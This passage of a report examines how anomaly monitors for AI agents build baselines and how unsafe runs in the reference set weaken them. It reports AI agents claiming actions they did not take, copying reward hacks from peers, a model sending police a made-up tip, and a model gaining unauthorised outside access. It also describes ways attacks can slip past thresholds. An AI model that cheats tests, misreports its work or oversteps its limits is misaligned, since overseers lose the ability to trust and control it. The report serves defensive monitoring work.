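A reference set made up only of runs that completed their tasks can still contain unsafe behaviour. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, and had GPT-5 check each transcript against the company's policy and the correct answer. Depending on the model and type of task, 27% to 78% of the successful runs contained a violation. Violations included acting against policy, misstating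 it, inventing a detail such as a price, and claiming to have done something the agent hadn't done.

Not all of these violations are dangerous, since the count also includes ignoring a customer's question. GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as those of the other models, and a manual analysis of 131 cases found faults in the benchmark. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but even 27% is far above a 5% target. Even if all those runs had the highest scores, the monitor would flag fewer than a fifth of them. Many would probably not score highly, because a run that quotes the wrong refund policy can have the same number of calls as one that quotes the right policy.

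### A contamination test on agent runs

Naagarajan and Streif tested the effect of contamination by adding failed runs to their 21 successful reference runs from τ-bench. They recomputed both baselines, scored the remaining runs, and averaged the results over 50 random draws.

| Failed runs added | Share of reference set | AUROC, activations | AUROC, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.842 | 0.857 |
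| 1 | 4.5% | 0.846 | 0.852 |
| 2 | 8.7% | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 19.2% | 0.848 | 0.816 |
| 9 | 30% | 0.849 | 0.753 |

The activation detector ranked runs equally well throughout, while the text detector got steadily worse. Naagarajan and Streif attribute this to how each baseline is computed. The activation baseline averages over steps, and most steps of a failed run look normal until the agent gives up. The text baseline averages over whole runs, so each failed run, with its distinctive closing message, counts as much as a successful one. Some failed runs had only one step, in which the agent handed the customer to a human. Such a run adds only one step to the activation baseline but counts as a full run in the text baseline.

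As with small baselines, the threshold can stop working even when AUROC is stable. With 30 reference runs and a 10% limit, only three can score above the threshold. Even if all three were failures, six of the nine added failures would be at or below it. New failures of the same kind should score similarly, so the monitor would catch roughly a third of them at best, compared with 56% when the reference set was clean. Recall could therefore fall by two-fifths or more while AUROC stayed at 0.849, and this test would not detect the drop.

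The result may not apply to harmful actions either. Most of the failures were omissions, and Naagarajan and Streif warn that subtle harmful actions may need other signals. Averaging over steps can even make contamination worse when an attack takes many steps. If 10 of the shop's 100 reference runs are attacks with 11 calls each and the other 90 have 4 calls each, the attacks make up 23% of all steps. If a planted instruction adds an outside address to every confirmation email, there are no normal email steps left to outweigh the bad ones.

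### Agents may be less safe on their first task

Unsafe runs may also be more common at certain points in an agent's work. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, tested whether an agent is equally safe throughout a session. They wrote 400 user requests for the agent to do something harmful with its tools, such as booking flights with a stolen credit card. Before each request, the agent completed 0 to 20 ordinary tasks, such as checking a balance, in the same conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the agent then took or tried to take the harmful action.

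All seven open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) were safer after 20 ordinary tasks than at the start. The share of harmful requests they handled safely rose by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 6% to 58%, and the largest Gemma 4 model tested improved from 83% to 92%. Most of the improvement came in the first five tasks. The average share across the seven models was 47% on the first task, 67% after five ordinary tasks and 72% after 20.

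To find the cause, Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the earlier conversation. The table gives averages over the seven models after 20 earlier exchanges.

| Earlier requests | Agent's earlier responses | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 72% |
| Real | Empty | 71% |
| Real | A short agreeable sentence | 81% |
| Real | Random text | 85% |
| Empty | Real | 62% |
| Random text | Real | 64% |
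| Random text | Random text | 62% |
| Empty | Empty | 54% |

Adding real requests to an otherwise empty conversation raised safety by 17 points, while adding real responses raised it by 8. Sun and colleagues conclude that the ordinary requests are the main cause, and hypothesise that they activate an "agent persona" that makes the model more cautious. The highest safety figures call for caution, because agents with agreeable or random responses in their history became much worse at using tools. Some of them may have avoided harm only because they stopped calling tools.

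Sun and colleagues propose a *warm-up* in which the agent completes 5 to 10 ordinary tasks before a user arrives and keeps them in its conversation history. With 20 real tasks, safety rose by an average of 23 points on AgentHarm, a benchmark of explicitly harmful requests, and by 8 on Agent Safety Bench, where the harm is often less obvious. Average performance on two tool-use benchmarks hardly changed. Sun and colleagues say the warm-up adds almost no computation, but the model has to process the warm-up conversation again, or keep it in memory, for every later step.

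Sun and colleagues also tested a simpler measure, adding a sentence or two to the agent's standing instructions that told it to prioritise safety and refuse harmful requests. With this instruction, six of the seven models were at least as safe on their first task as they were after 20 warm-up tasks, or less than 4 points short. The seventh, Llama-3.1-8B, reached only 15%. Most models were safest with both measures, so the shop should add the instruction first and then test whether a warm-up still helps.

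The gap does not appear in every model. After extra safety training, Qwen3-4B handled 91% of harmful requests safely when they came first and 86% when they came after 20 ordinary tasks, although the training badly damaged its ability to use tools. The study did not test closed models or prompt injections, so it doesn't show whether a warm-up would protect the shop's agent from an instruction hidden in a complaint.

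### The start of a session and the start of a deployment

Sun and colleagues use "cold start" to mean the beginning of a session, but for a monitor it means the beginning of a deployment. An agent that doesn't remember earlier sessions starts with no more conversation history for its thousandth customer than for its first. A warm-up doesn't give the monitor a baseline, and the agent's first task in a session is no safer once the monitor has a good one.

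The two problems could still interact, although Sun and colleagues did not test this. If early sessions are short, the reference set will consist mostly of first tasks, when the agent is most likely to obey a harmful request. Llama-3.3-70B handled 76% of harmful requests unsafely on the first task and 47% after five other tasks. At those rates, if 1% of the shop's requests were harmful, unsafe runs would make up 0.76% of a reference set of first tasks and 0.47% of a set taken later in sessions. The difference is small in normal use, but it could matter if the reference set includes a trial in which testers deliberately make harmful requests. If 20% of requests were harmful, the figures would be about 15% and 9%.

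The shop can record each run's position in its session and make sure the reference set includes runs from later positions. It should leave warm-up tasks out of the set, because no customer asked for them. If it introduces a warm-up after building the baseline, it should check whether the agent's ordinary behaviour has changed too.

### When a whole group shares a fault

Comparing an agent with its peers can't reveal a fault they all share, and agents that see one another's work may pick up faults from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy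 that test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. An automatic check marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The effect varied between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

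Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 also cheated. In networks of 256 agents with no acceptance labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Vaid did not test monitors, but the findings have serious consequences for a borrowed baseline. Suppose the shop's 12 agents share a file of notes, and one of them writes that refunds go through faster if the agent ticks "identity checked" without checking. If 11 agents adopt the shortcut, a comparison with peers will flag the one that still checks. Partial pooling makes this worse, because the more alike the agents are, the more weight it gives their average in a new agent's baseline. And if the shop selects reference runs with the same automatic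 check that accepted the shortcut, runs that used it will enter the baseline marked as successful.

The shop should therefore prefer peers that do not share notes or memory, and count a group that does as closer to one source of evidence than to twelve. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Warnings also reduced cheating. When honest agents in the networks posted that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

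Vaid's findings also suggest a limit to the warm-up. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of these agents, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rates were 39% and 32%. Ordinary work in a conversation history can make an agent safer, but an accepted violation can make it less safe, so the shop should check its warm-up tasks before using them.

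These results come from programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, so the rates in a shop could be very different. Vaid also cites another study in which a Claude model copied cheats more readily than a GPT model, so a model that resisted in these experiments may not resist elsewhere.

### Reviewing the highest-scoring reference runs

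The most direct remedy is to find the unsafe runs and remove them. Bashari and colleagues had a person check the 50 reference cases with the highest scores, and removed only those the person confirmed as bad. The table compares this with other methods on the six image data sets, with a 1% target and 5% contamination. It shows detection relative to using the contaminated set unchanged.

| Treatment of the reference set | Detection | Normal images flagged |
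|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.4% |
| Remove the top 5% without checking | 4.16 | 3.6% |
| Check the top 50 and remove bad cases | 1.79 | 0.8% |
| Check 50 random cases and keep only the good ones | 0 | 0% |
| Remove every bad case | 1.96 | 0.9% |

Checking the top 50 cases recovered most of the lost detection without flagging more than the permitted 1% of normal images. Checking 50 random cases and discarding the rest left too few to support the 1% target, so that monitor never flagged anything. Removing the top 5% without checking them caught the largest number of abnormal images, but only by flagging more than three times the permitted share of normal ones.

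Reading the 10 highest-scoring of the shop's 100 reference runs would cost £50 and find all 10 unsafe ones. The proof by Bashari and colleagues covers only five checks for a set of this size at a 5% target, but in their experiments the method also stayed within its target with more checks. A different person should do this second reading, since the first reviewer approved these runs. Even if the second reviewer finds only eight of the ten, the remaining two make up 2% of the set, and a threshold set just below the top 5% of scores will again catch runs like them.

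If reviewers remove runs from the baseline merely because they are unusual, rare legitimate work is more likely to be flagged. Suppose all 100 runs were good and a cautious reviewer removed the five strangest, perhaps those from a product recall. A threshold set to flag 5% of the remaining 95 would then flag nearly 10% of good runs. The shop should therefore keep odd runs that turn out to be legitimate. It also needs random audits, because reviewers who read only the highest-scoring runs will miss unsafe runs that look ordinary.

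### Averages that resist outliers

The monitor can also use statistics that a few extreme runs can't change much. *Trimmed estimates* leave out a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. A common alternative replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their median.

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) compares such measures by their *breakdown value*, the smallest share of the data that, if replaced, could push an estimate arbitrarily far. In a large sample, it is practically 0% for the mean and standard deviation, 25% for the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) and about 50% for the median and the MAD.

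Suppose good runs average 4 tool calls with a standard deviation of 1.4, and 10% of the reference runs are attacks with 12 calls. The attacks raise the mean to 4.8 and the standard deviation to about 2.8, so an attack is only 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, and a limit of three standard deviations would miss it. If the monitor instead uses the median and the median absolute deviation, rescaled to match the standard deviation of normally distributed data, the same attack is about 4.9 units from the median, and a limit of three would catch it.

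These statistics don't fix a percentile threshold. The attacks would score higher, but the 95th percentile of the reference scores would still fall among the attacks' scores. The shop would have to use a fixed limit, such as three units, or clean the reference scores as well.

The MAD also needs more data than the standard deviation to be equally precise. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) gives its efficiency on clean, normally distributed data as about 0.37, so a MAD from 59 runs is about as precise as a standard deviation from 22. The MAD can fail on simple counts too. If more than half of all runs send exactly one email, the MAD is zero, and a run that sends two is infinitely many MADs from the median.

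A monitor using the median and the MAD can't distinguish rare legitimate behaviour from an attack. If product recalls make up 5% of the shop's work and usually take 12 calls, the monitor will flag almost every recall. A separate baseline for recalls would solve this, but it would have its own cold start.

### Requiring a path to occur more than once

For lists of permitted paths, Abaev and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum frequency or having staff review rare inputs. Suppose the shop adds a path to its list only after seeing it in three of 500 runs. An unsafe path that occurs once in 1,000 runs then has a 1.4% chance of getting onto the list, compared with 39% if one occurrence is enough. However, a legitimate path that occurs once in 250 runs has a 68% chance of being left out. If it is left out, it will cause a false alarm about once every 250 runs until someone adds it.

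A minimum frequency doesn't exclude a fault that affects many runs. Behaviour caused by an instruction planted in the refund rules could occur three times within an hour, and so could a shortcut that spreads between agents. Requiring three different customers would exclude one persistent attacker but not a poisoned document that the agent reads for everyone. The shop could require staff to read every path that reaches the minimum frequency, and let them approve a rarer path after one occurrence.

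### Prohibitions and later checks

Some actions, such as sending customer data to an unknown address or refunding more than the customer paid, should raise an alarm however common they are in the reference set. The monitor has to check for these actions separately from the anomaly score. If the checks were just another feature in the score, unsafe behaviour in the reference set could make a violation look normal, or several ordinary features could outweigh it.

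A prohibition can also stop legitimate work that its author didn't foresee. A customer injured by a faulty kettle may be due compensation above the purchase price, and a move to new accounting software may require an export of customer records. The shop can let a member of staff approve such a case once without changing the rule or adding the run to the baseline. This adds little work if exceptions are rare, but an urgent recall could leave many customers waiting for the same employee.

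The shop can also rescore its early runs once it has later ones to compare them with. Suppose the planted instruction to copy an outside address affected the first 400 runs, and the shop then replaced the document without noticing the instruction. A baseline built from the next 400 runs would show one recipient per email, so all the early runs that sent confirmations would stand out for having two. The shop would then know which customers to warn, though it couldn't undo the leak. It would need to keep the two periods separate, because a baseline built from all 800 runs would treat both one and two recipients as common.

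Scoring the early runs again does not reveal unsafe behaviour that continued through both periods. It also flags legitimate work that happened only in the first period, such as a product recall in the launch month. Even if nothing had changed, a 5% threshold would flag about 20 of the 400 early runs, which would cost £100 to review. The shop also has to keep the full traces, including customers' personal data, long enough to make the comparison.

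## Deployed systems, surveys and incident reports

The evidence so far comes mostly from calculations, benchmarks and simulations. Product documentation from companies that sell or run agent monitors describes what a monitor should do, but not how often it succeeds. Surveys record what security staff think of their own monitoring. Incident reports describe real failures, but usually leave out how many runs went well, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

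### Amazon's two to four weeks

*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, recommends collecting data on each agent for two to four weeks to establish a baseline. The data include how often the agent picks each tool, hands a case to a human and completes its task. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends the same period because detectors with too little history raise false alarms, and staff lose confidence in the whole system.

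AWS counts weeks, but the reliability of a threshold depends on the number of runs. An agent that runs 100 times a day would have 1,400 runs after two weeks, well above the 299 needed for a 1% false-positive limit with 95% confidence. An agent that runs once a day would have 28 after four weeks, one short of the 29 needed for a 10% limit. Counting weeks does ensure that the data include weekends and perhaps a month-end, so the shop should wait until it has both enough weeks and enough runs.

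After this period, AWS suggests a warning at two standard deviations from normal and a critical alert at three. If only high values trigger alerts, a normally distributed metric will trigger a warning 2.3% of the time and a critical alert 0.13% of the time. If the shop checks four metrics every hour, such as tool calls and the cost of each completed task, it will check 96 values a day, and staff would get about two false warnings a day and a false critical alert about every eight days. Costs tend to have a long upper tail, so false critical alerts would probably be more frequent.

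AWS also suggests initial thresholds for four expensive kinds of failure. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes.

| Problem | Initial threshold | Past data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses too many tokens in a reasoning loop | 5 times the session average | Earlier sessions |
| Burst of tool calls | 3 times the baseline rate | A baseline |
| Stored memory grows too fast | Doubling within an hour | The last hour |
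| Several agents run up costs together | 2 times the historical average | Earlier costs |

Only the memory limit could work on an agent's first day. The others need an average, which a new agent doesn't have unless the shop borrows one.

These multiples are also too loose to catch many attacks. The shop's first agent averaged 4 tool calls per run with a standard deviation of 1.4, and its hijacked run made 11 calls. If the shop applied the multiple of three to calls per run, the limit would be 12 and the hijacked run would pass. A limit set three standard deviations above the mean would be 8.2 calls and would catch it. AWS offers the multiples to limit costs, and the shop shouldn't rely on them for security.

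AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns against using anomaly detection without first establishing a baseline, but has no separate instructions for the weeks before the baseline is ready. Some of the other tools it describes could help. One AWS service, GuardDuty, looks for connections to known malicious addresses, which requires no history of the agent. Another service scores the agent's work for correctness, choice of tools and safety. AWS suggests watching for a sudden drop in these scores, which requires earlier scores. An operator could also set a minimum score from the first run.

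AWS recommends automatic containment for severe anomalies, in which software saves the agent's state, revokes its credentials and notifies the systems that depend on it. It also recommends that more than one person approve the agent's return. If the early baseline is poor, a false alarm could stop all refunds until two members of staff are free. During the first weeks, the shop should limit automatic containment to prohibited actions, such as sending customer data to an unknown address.

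AWS advises against keeping the original baseline once the agent is established, because normal behaviour changes and a frozen baseline will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It recommends weekly rolling windows for agents that developers are still changing, and monthly or longer windows for stable agents.

A short window adapts to bad behaviour as quickly as to good, so if a planted instruction goes unnoticed for a week, the runs it affected can fill a weekly window. Slow changes can also escape notice. If the share of cases that the agent hands to humans grows by 5% a week, no week looks very different from the one before, but the share doubles in about 14 weeks. The shop should keep its first checked baseline and compare new runs with both that and the latest window.

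### Google's layers and entry conditions

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that analyses agents' logs in near real time without slowing the agents down. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan all the traffic for unusual sessions. A language model then examines the flagged sessions and produces a verdict with an explanation, and another layer analyses individual tool calls. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the service was in private preview in September.

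Google supplies default detectors for problems such as tool misuse, abuse of privileges and agents that abandon their assigned role. These follow general threat categories, so an operator doesn't have to write its own rules before launch. The overview doesn't specify a learning period for the statistical models, although the rest of the system depends on them. If those models flagged 40% of a new agent's hijacked sessions and the language model recognised 90% of the flagged ones, the service would catch 36% of the hijacked sessions.

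Pogorelec describes an inventory agent whose user asks to see 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or clearly breaks a policy, but the pattern may be unusual. The monitor can check whether users of an established agent often do this, but on an agent's first day it can't distinguish doing a thorough stock check from copying the catalogue.

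To be eligible, an agent must run on Google's Agent Runtime and use version 1.2 or later of Google's Python development kit. Its logs must be in the US and include the text of prompts and responses. The agent must also have some recorded activity before Google can enrol it, and someone then has to switch the analysis on. The first customers' runs could therefore go unanalysed unless the shop makes test runs and enrols the agent before launch. Ineligible agents don't appear in Google's list of monitored agents, so an operator who relies on that list could overlook them.

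Google is also working on letting users write their own detectors in plain language and test them on past traffic. A new agent has no past traffic, so the shop would have to test its detectors on staged runs.

### Microsoft's identities and checks on single calls

Microsoft gives each managed agent an identity in Entra, its directory of accounts. This identity comes with owners, sign-in logs and risk scoring, according to *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026). It makes it easier to record one agent's behaviour without mixing in the actions of others, but it doesn't show which behaviour is normal.

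Microsoft Defender can also inspect each tool call by agents built in Copilot Studio before it runs, and block suspicious ones such as attempted prompt injections. In principle, a check on a single call can work from an agent's first run. The default rule is in audit mode, which records suspicious calls without stopping them. Scalzi recommends adding a rule that blocks these calls for all agents.

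Either setting has risks for a new agent, because audit mode lets attacks through and blocking may stop legitimate refunds. The shop could use audit mode during test runs, count the harmless calls the rule would have blocked, and switch to blocking before launch.

Defender can also monitor coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on employees' computers. This feature is still in beta, and Scalzi advises testing it on a few devices first.

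### A profile that new copies inherit

Many companies run agents on Kubernetes, which starts and stops copies of a program as needed. Each copy runs in a *pod*, and Kubernetes creates the pods from a lasting description called a *Deployment*. In *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, Hirschberg (2026) argues that a separate baseline for each pod is useless because many pods last only minutes or a few hours. ARMO, the security company Hirschberg co-founded, keeps one profile for the whole Deployment, which a new pod inherits at once, with "no learning window, no detection gap".

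This is a claim about design, and it is plausible for restarts. If the shop's refund agent restarts with the same model, instructions and tools, its old profile should still apply. But the first pod of a new Deployment has no profile to inherit, so a new agent still has a cold start. "No detection gap" is a stronger claim than "no learning window", because a monitor that starts immediately can still miss attacks. ARMO could test the claim by comparing false alarms and missed attacks in new pods with those in older ones.

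A changed agent may also inherit an outdated profile. Hirschberg acknowledges that models, prompts and tools can change weekly or daily, and suggests asking whether a change in behaviour coincided with a recorded update, whether the agent's other behaviour stayed the same, and whether its use of computing resources stayed within the usual range.

In one of Hirschberg's examples, an agent starts using a new access role two hours after an update. The update changed only the agent's prompt, which wouldn't normally require a new role, so staff should investigate. The advice is sensible, but an attack that adds one recipient to each email just after an update could pass all three tests.

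### A survey of security teams

Abnormal AI, which sells security software based on behavioural analysis, asked security professionals how effectively their organisations could establish and maintain baselines for AI agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, reports that nearly half answered "not at all effective" and about two in five answered "very" or "extremely" effective.

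Only about one in eight gave an answer in between, which is unusual for a question of this kind. The reason may be that only about half of the organisations keep baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for users' sign-ins. Many of those who answered "not at all effective" may work for organisations that have never tried. If so, the result reflects how few organisations have started keeping baselines for agents more than how difficult it is to keep them.

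Respondents' confidence also doesn't match their coverage. About 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities (the accounts software uses) than from people. If the same respondents answered both questions, at least a fifth said this without a baseline for AI agents.

Abnormal AI, the survey's sponsor, benefits if readers conclude that they need better behavioural monitoring. It reports that 43% of respondents expect AI agents to be their largest investment in such monitoring over the next two years, more than three times the share for the next most common answer. The company's interest may have influenced which questions it asked and which results it highlighted, though that doesn't make the answers false. The answers are also opinions about agents in general, so they can't show how well monitoring works in an agent's first weeks.

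One security chief in the report described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. In such a case, staff may see the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent produced it. An agent created for a single job will never build its own baseline, so its monitor has to use a baseline for the agent's role or rely on fallback detectors.

### How OpenAI introduces a new model

AI companies also face a cold start whenever they train a model. OpenAI divides a model's early life into three stages, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for each: isolated environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for use by its own staff, and protection against misuse and misalignment for public release.

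According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without internet access, and its systems automatically stop a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. They can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures limit the damage from a bad first run without requiring anyone to know what is normal for the model. The shop could do something similar by running its new agent in a test copy of its systems.

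OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, though OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration. A count of clean runs, like the one in the shop's review schedule, could be part of the evidence.

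OpenAI also uses several layers of monitoring inside the company. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. The model-based reviewer can read a new model's traces from the first day, but the probes may need retraining because a new model can represent the same behaviour differently.

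OpenAI tests these monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. The audits are especially important for a new model because the recorded incidents come from earlier models. Internal traffic also provides a record of how the model behaves before release, although employees probably make different requests than the public does.

### A false tip to the police

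On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model to think of example tasks for random web pages and carry them out, and one page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the website contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police department had already flagged the tip as spam and never passed it on for investigation.

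Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other unintended actions, such as exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around a restriction on paid data. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

At the time of the tip, Anthropic's monitoring of evaluations was limited. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, says the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts after the evaluations finished. If this practice applied to the test with random web pages, perhaps no monitor read the transcript that summer.

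Missing history probably wasn't the main problem, since Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and the model was not new. Even a baseline might not have helped. Each run took the model to an unfamiliar page, and filling in forms was probably a common task, so a monitor that counted tool calls might not have detected anything unusual.

The instructions were a more important weakness. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. A monitor that compared the run with these instructions could easily have approved it. A rule against sending forms to real organisations would have worked from the first run, but only if someone had thought to include it.

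By the end of August, Anthropic had deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and ends the task if a model unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier might not have stopped the tip, because the test was supposed to use real websites. Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its models' hacking abilities to run a monitor that is told which targets and actions the test allows. This monitor needs no record of the model's past behaviour, but its effectiveness depends on how completely someone has described those limits.

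After finding the tip and the other cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built a tool that blocked all the described cases in tests. Because those cases prompted the tool's development, the tests are weak evidence of how well it will catch new ones, and they don't measure how much harmless work it will block.

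### An incident that took seven months to find

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test, but Anthropic didn't find the incident until August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three other incidents, but left out a set of transcripts from test runs that also turned out to have internet access. Although the model was new, a better baseline wouldn't have helped, because the first search never covered the relevant transcripts.

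Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as severe.

Four in 481 million is not a failure rate for new agents, because all four incidents happened in tests built by one partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. The search also covered many other kinds of work, where such an incident may have been much less likely.

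The search's miss rate is also uncertain. It found all four known incidents, but even if those were a random sample of all such incidents, that result would give 95% confidence only that the search finds at least 47% of them. The police tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic published these results, but it doesn't contradict them because Anthropic considers the tip much less severe.

### Reviewers who dismiss real problems

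Anthropic also uses automated monitors to check its training environments for problems, such as tasks that a model can pass by cheating. The company reports that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. Reviewers dismissed some flagged environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

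Suppose 20 of the shop's 100 alerts are real, but staff make the same mistake and dismiss 5 of the real ones. The shop will measure its monitor's precision as 15% instead of 20%, and may relax the threshold to reduce false alarms. The 5 bad runs may also enter the reference set, labelled as checked by a person. A second person should therefore recheck a random sample of dismissed alerts, especially when the first reviewer has a long queue.

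### Error rates by agent age

No operator appears to publish false-positive or miss rates by agent age. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much worse a monitor performs in an agent's first week than after several months, or whether two to four weeks is long enough to establish a baseline.

A company with many agents could measure the monitor's early false-positive rate. Suppose it launches 50 agents and staff read the first 20 runs of each, 1,000 runs in total. If the monitor flags about 10% of the good runs, the estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points, or somewhat less precise because runs of the same agent resemble each other. The company could then do the same for runs 501 to 520. It should also restart the run count after a model update.

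Miss rates would be harder to measure. If 1% of runs are bad, the first 1,000 runs would include only about ten bad ones. The company would need to stage the same attacks on new and established agents and compare how many the monitor catches.
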